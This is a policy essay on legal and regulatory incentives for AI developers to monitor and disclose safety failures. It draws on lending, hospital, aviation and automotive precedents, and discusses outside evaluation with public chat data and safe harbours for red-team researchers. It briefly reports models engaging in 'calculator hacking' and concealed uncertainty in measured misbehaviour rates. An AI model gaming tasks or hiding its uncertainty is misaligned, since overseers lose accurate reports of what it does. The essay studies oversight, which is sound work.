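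In a typical test, a bank sends pairs of testers who are alike except for their race to ask about the same mortgage. If the results show that the bank has probably broken the law, they are privileged only if the bank takes corrective action, such as retraining staff or changing a policy. Regulators and people suing under the federal lending laws generally can't obtain privileged results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.15*, lets a bank reveal that it ran a test, but not what the test found, without losing the privilege.

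The duty to correct can determine whether a company fixes the faults it finds. In the earlier example, the repair costs 60 and the monitoring data is worth another 4 to the company. If the privilege also covered companies that did nothing, K, the liability for a known fault, would fall from 90 to 50. The company would monitor but leave the fault unrepaired, because the repair would cost more than the liability. If the privilege depends on a repair, K stays at 90 while R falls to 0. The total gain from monitoring is then 2.4, so the company monitors and would fix what it found.

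Lenders seem to have made little use of the privilege. Federal Reserve officials told GAO in 2009 that few lenders sent out testers, and that the privilege limited what bank examiners could do with the results. When the final rules came out, BankersOnline had complained that the safe harbour was small and hard to qualify for.

The privilege's narrowness would be a bigger problem for AI developers than for lenders. It covers only new information, such as the testers' experiences, and excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. A safety dashboard is that sort of analysis, because it counts things in past conversations. A copy of the lending rule would therefore protect an experiment in which testers pose as suicidal teenagers, but not production monitoring. Lawyers could dispute whether it covers deployment simulation, which adds new replies to old conversations.

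### Protecting hospitals and pilots

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers hospitals broader protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from many hospitals. Patients who sue generally can't obtain that analysis. The organisation looks for patterns that no single hospital could see, and can contribute to a national database.

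The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that the programme had helped some hospitals but fallen short nationally. Twenty years after the law passed, hospitals were still unsure what it protected, and definitions of harm varied so widely that reports were difficult to combine. In a 2019 review, HHS OIG had found that 31 of 74 patient safety organisations couldn't contribute to the national database because they didn't use its standard formats.

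A privilege also can't protect findings that nobody makes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals often failed to follow up on even the events they caught. Of the 48 caught events that inspectors had enough information to assess, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, protects individuals rather than organisations. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report the mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. If the pilot files within ten days and the mistake wasn't deliberate, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the mistake another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.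 The system has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust it, partly because NASA can't punish them. But because people choose what to report, nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a mistake happens.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on AI risk but doesn't regulate developers. The database could alert one developer to a fault that another had found. Pilots report their own mistakes and fear the regulator, but an engineer who reports alarming monitoring data is reporting the employer's mistake and fears being fired. An AI version would therefore need protection against retaliation as well as anonymity.

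### Protecting repairs

Fixing a fault can create evidence too. If a developer strengthens its self-harm safeguard a month after a user's death, the family's lawyer will want to tell the jury that the company could have done it earlier. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops the lawyer from using the change to prove negligence or a defect. The lawyer can still use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that no better safeguard was possible.

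Many federal courts apply the rule to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it, so a report on the old safeguard can still reach the jury. California's supreme court went further in 1974 and refused to apply the state's version of the rule in strict product liability cases, where the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. The court doubted that a maker of mass-produced goods would leave a defect in place, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case. That doubt seems at least as justified for the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The court's reasoning also suggests that protecting repairs does less for safety than the rule's supporters hope.

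### What victims lose

Each of these protections takes something away from injured people, but they lose much less if the law protects a company's analysis and not the facts behind it. PYMNTS describes a ruling of this kind in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit alleging that Workday's hiring software discriminates against applicants. Workday had to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits, but could withhold the analyses, which its lawyers had directed.

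| Protection | What the injured person can't use | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-lending privilege | Results of voluntary tests | Loan files, lending policies, and the method and scope of the test |
| Patient Safety Act | Analysis prepared for a patient safety organisation | Medical records and other original records |
| Aviation reporting | The pilot's report to NASA | Flight data, radar records and witnesses |
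| Rule 407 | The repair, as proof of fault | The old design and often the investigation |

Supporters of a privilege reply that victims lose nothing, because the company would never have produced the evidence without it. This is true only for companies that would not otherwise have looked for the evidence, and legislators can't easily tell which companies those are. The lending rule partly addresses this problem. Once a lender has admitted a violation or a court has found one, the court can demand the test results to help set the penalty.

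A privilege that covers a company's analysis but not the underlying facts works only if the facts are preserved. Someone suing an AI developer could recalculate a failure rate from the conversations, at some expense. But if the developer deleted the conversations after 30 days and kept only its privileged analysis, the plaintiff would have access to neither. Unlike the lending rule, a privilege for AI monitoring would therefore need to require the company to preserve a de-identified sample large enough for another expert to repeat the measurement.

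### Compulsory reports and inspections

Carmakers have less freedom to stay ignorant. After Firestone tyre failures on Ford Explorers contributed to more than 200 deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to early-warning rules. These require large carmakers to send the federal road-safety regulator quarterly counts of death and injury claims, complaints, warranty repairs and dealer reports, broken down by model and component. A jump in steering repairs can point to a defect before many people crash.

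The system depends on honest reports and an attentive regulator, and it has sometimes lacked both. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, and agreed in 2015 to pay $70 million for this and other reporting failures. General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 over an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, a fault that its compensation fund linked to 124 deaths. The regulator had considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times. HHS OIG found a similar problem in hospitals, which reported far less harm than federal and state officials expected them to report.

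An AI version could require developers to publish prevalence figures on a schedule. Williams and colleagues recommend a similar but voluntary practice, in which developers publish forecasts and follow-up measurements like those OpenAI released for GPT-5.4. Trout and colleagues want compulsory disclosure, but only for severe incidents, modeled on the SEC's rules for cyberattacks.

Requiring developers to publish prevalence figures on a schedule could reward bad monitoring. Suppose two chatbots each do something dangerous in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and human reviewers remove all the false alarms. A developer whose classifier catches 90% of the cases would report 18, and one whose classifier catches 45% would report 9, so the second chatbot would look twice as safe. A regulator could prevent this by giving every developer the same set of hand-checked conversations to test its classifier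 on, and requiring each to publish its catch rate alongside its prevalence figure.

Lending provides some evidence that a common method helps. In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors described how lenders test their algorithms for discrimination. Lenders often don't know a borrower's race, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had published a way to estimate it from surname and address, and the industry adopted that method as a standard. Where regulators gave no clear guidance, practices varied widely, and some lenders rejected any fairer model that was even slightly less accurate.

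The interviews also suggest that inspections work better than the threat of lawsuits. Bank regulators can routinely examine a lender's testing without suspecting wrongdoing. One lawyer said the firm searched for fairer models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of litigation risk. Another said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk, the problem the privilege was meant to solve. The interviewees know why their own firms test, but these are the impressions of people who agreed to talk, and none came from a small lender.

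Inspections also have drawbacks. Black and colleagues found that much of the work went into documents justifying a disparity to the examiner rather than into reducing it. Some lenders also kept test results from the engineers who built the models, so an engineer might learn that a model had to change but not what was wrong with it. Inspections also depend on who is in government. The bureau recently told its examiners to stop pursuing bias on statistical evidence alone, which largely ended such reviews. Illinois's annual audits of AI developers may last longer because a statute requires them, although private firms will conduct them.

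### Checks by outsiders

Outside researchers could catch a false safety figure without the company's cooperation if they had realistic conversations to test with. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their chats.

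Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had each of five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in OpenAI's private traffic. Williams and colleagues report that, for three of the models, forecasts from the public data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When replying to the public conversations, GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the models that produced the original chats never did it.

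These results are good for conversations two or three years old, but too coarse to settle most disputes. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, so if an outsider predicted 10 cases per 100,000, the true figure could be 1 or 100. OpenAI's estimate of GPT-5.4's harassment rate was too low by a factor of only 1.36. No test with WildChat could have detected that error, though a thirtyfold understatement would be much easier to catch.

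WildChat also misses some of the most important risks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so they provide little evidence about whether safeguards weaken over months, as the Raine family alleges. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned conduct from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold and made predictions of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

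The method could also compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings matched almost exactly. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the test with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

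Researchers who run such tests can be penalized for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers' terms of service banned most research into sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. Some researchers had responded by choosing less sensitive topics or sharing results only with friends. This evidence comes mainly from informal conversations, so it shows that some researchers fear being penalized but not how much research that fear has prevented.

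The group proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The laws that worry researchers most, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and a copyright provision against bypassing digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would also not suspend the accounts of vetted researchers.

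Developers object that criminals could pose as researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that the legal protection would cover only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, which a court could check afterwards. For accounts, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet applicants. Neither answer is perfect, because a dangerous prompt can spread before anyone checks who wrote it.

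OpenAI widened its protections for researchers after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, and Anthropic later began paying for reports of serious ways around its safeguards. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published standard terms that any AI company can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the terms build on the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. That decision doesn't stop a company from suing, so researchers still depend on each developer's promise not to.

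### Which rules work together

Holding a company liable for faults it should have found works better if outside researchers are also protected. Once a researcher has found a fault, the company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have, and it has actual knowledge of the fault from the day it receives a written report. The prevalence figures a company publishes on a schedule are also more credible if outsiders can detect the largest misstatements and auditors with access to the telemetry can check the rest.

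A company can be liable for ignorance and still have a privilege for self-testing. With U at 80 and R at 0, the gain from monitoring at a repair cost of 35 rises to 7.2. But a company that claims credit for testing must show that it tested properly. The lending rule handles this reasonably well by protecting a test's results but not its method or scope.

Each new reporting duty shrinks what a privilege can protect. The lending privilege excludes any test that the government requires, and in 2017 Florida's supreme court held that hospitals couldn't use the Patient Safety Act to withhold mistake reports that state law required them to keep. Lawmakers who want both a privilege and compulsory reporting could require developers to publish how often a failure happens, and extend the privilege only to voluntary work on why it happens.

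Limits on liability can remove the incentive to monitor altogether. American law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. The certification requirement is essential. If the law capped liability at 40 for every company, a company might find a fault that would cost 35 to repair, with 10 still owed for past harm. Repairing it would bring the total to 45, so the company would leave the fault alone and pay the 40. It would owe the same 40 if it had never looked, so it would gain nothing by monitoring.
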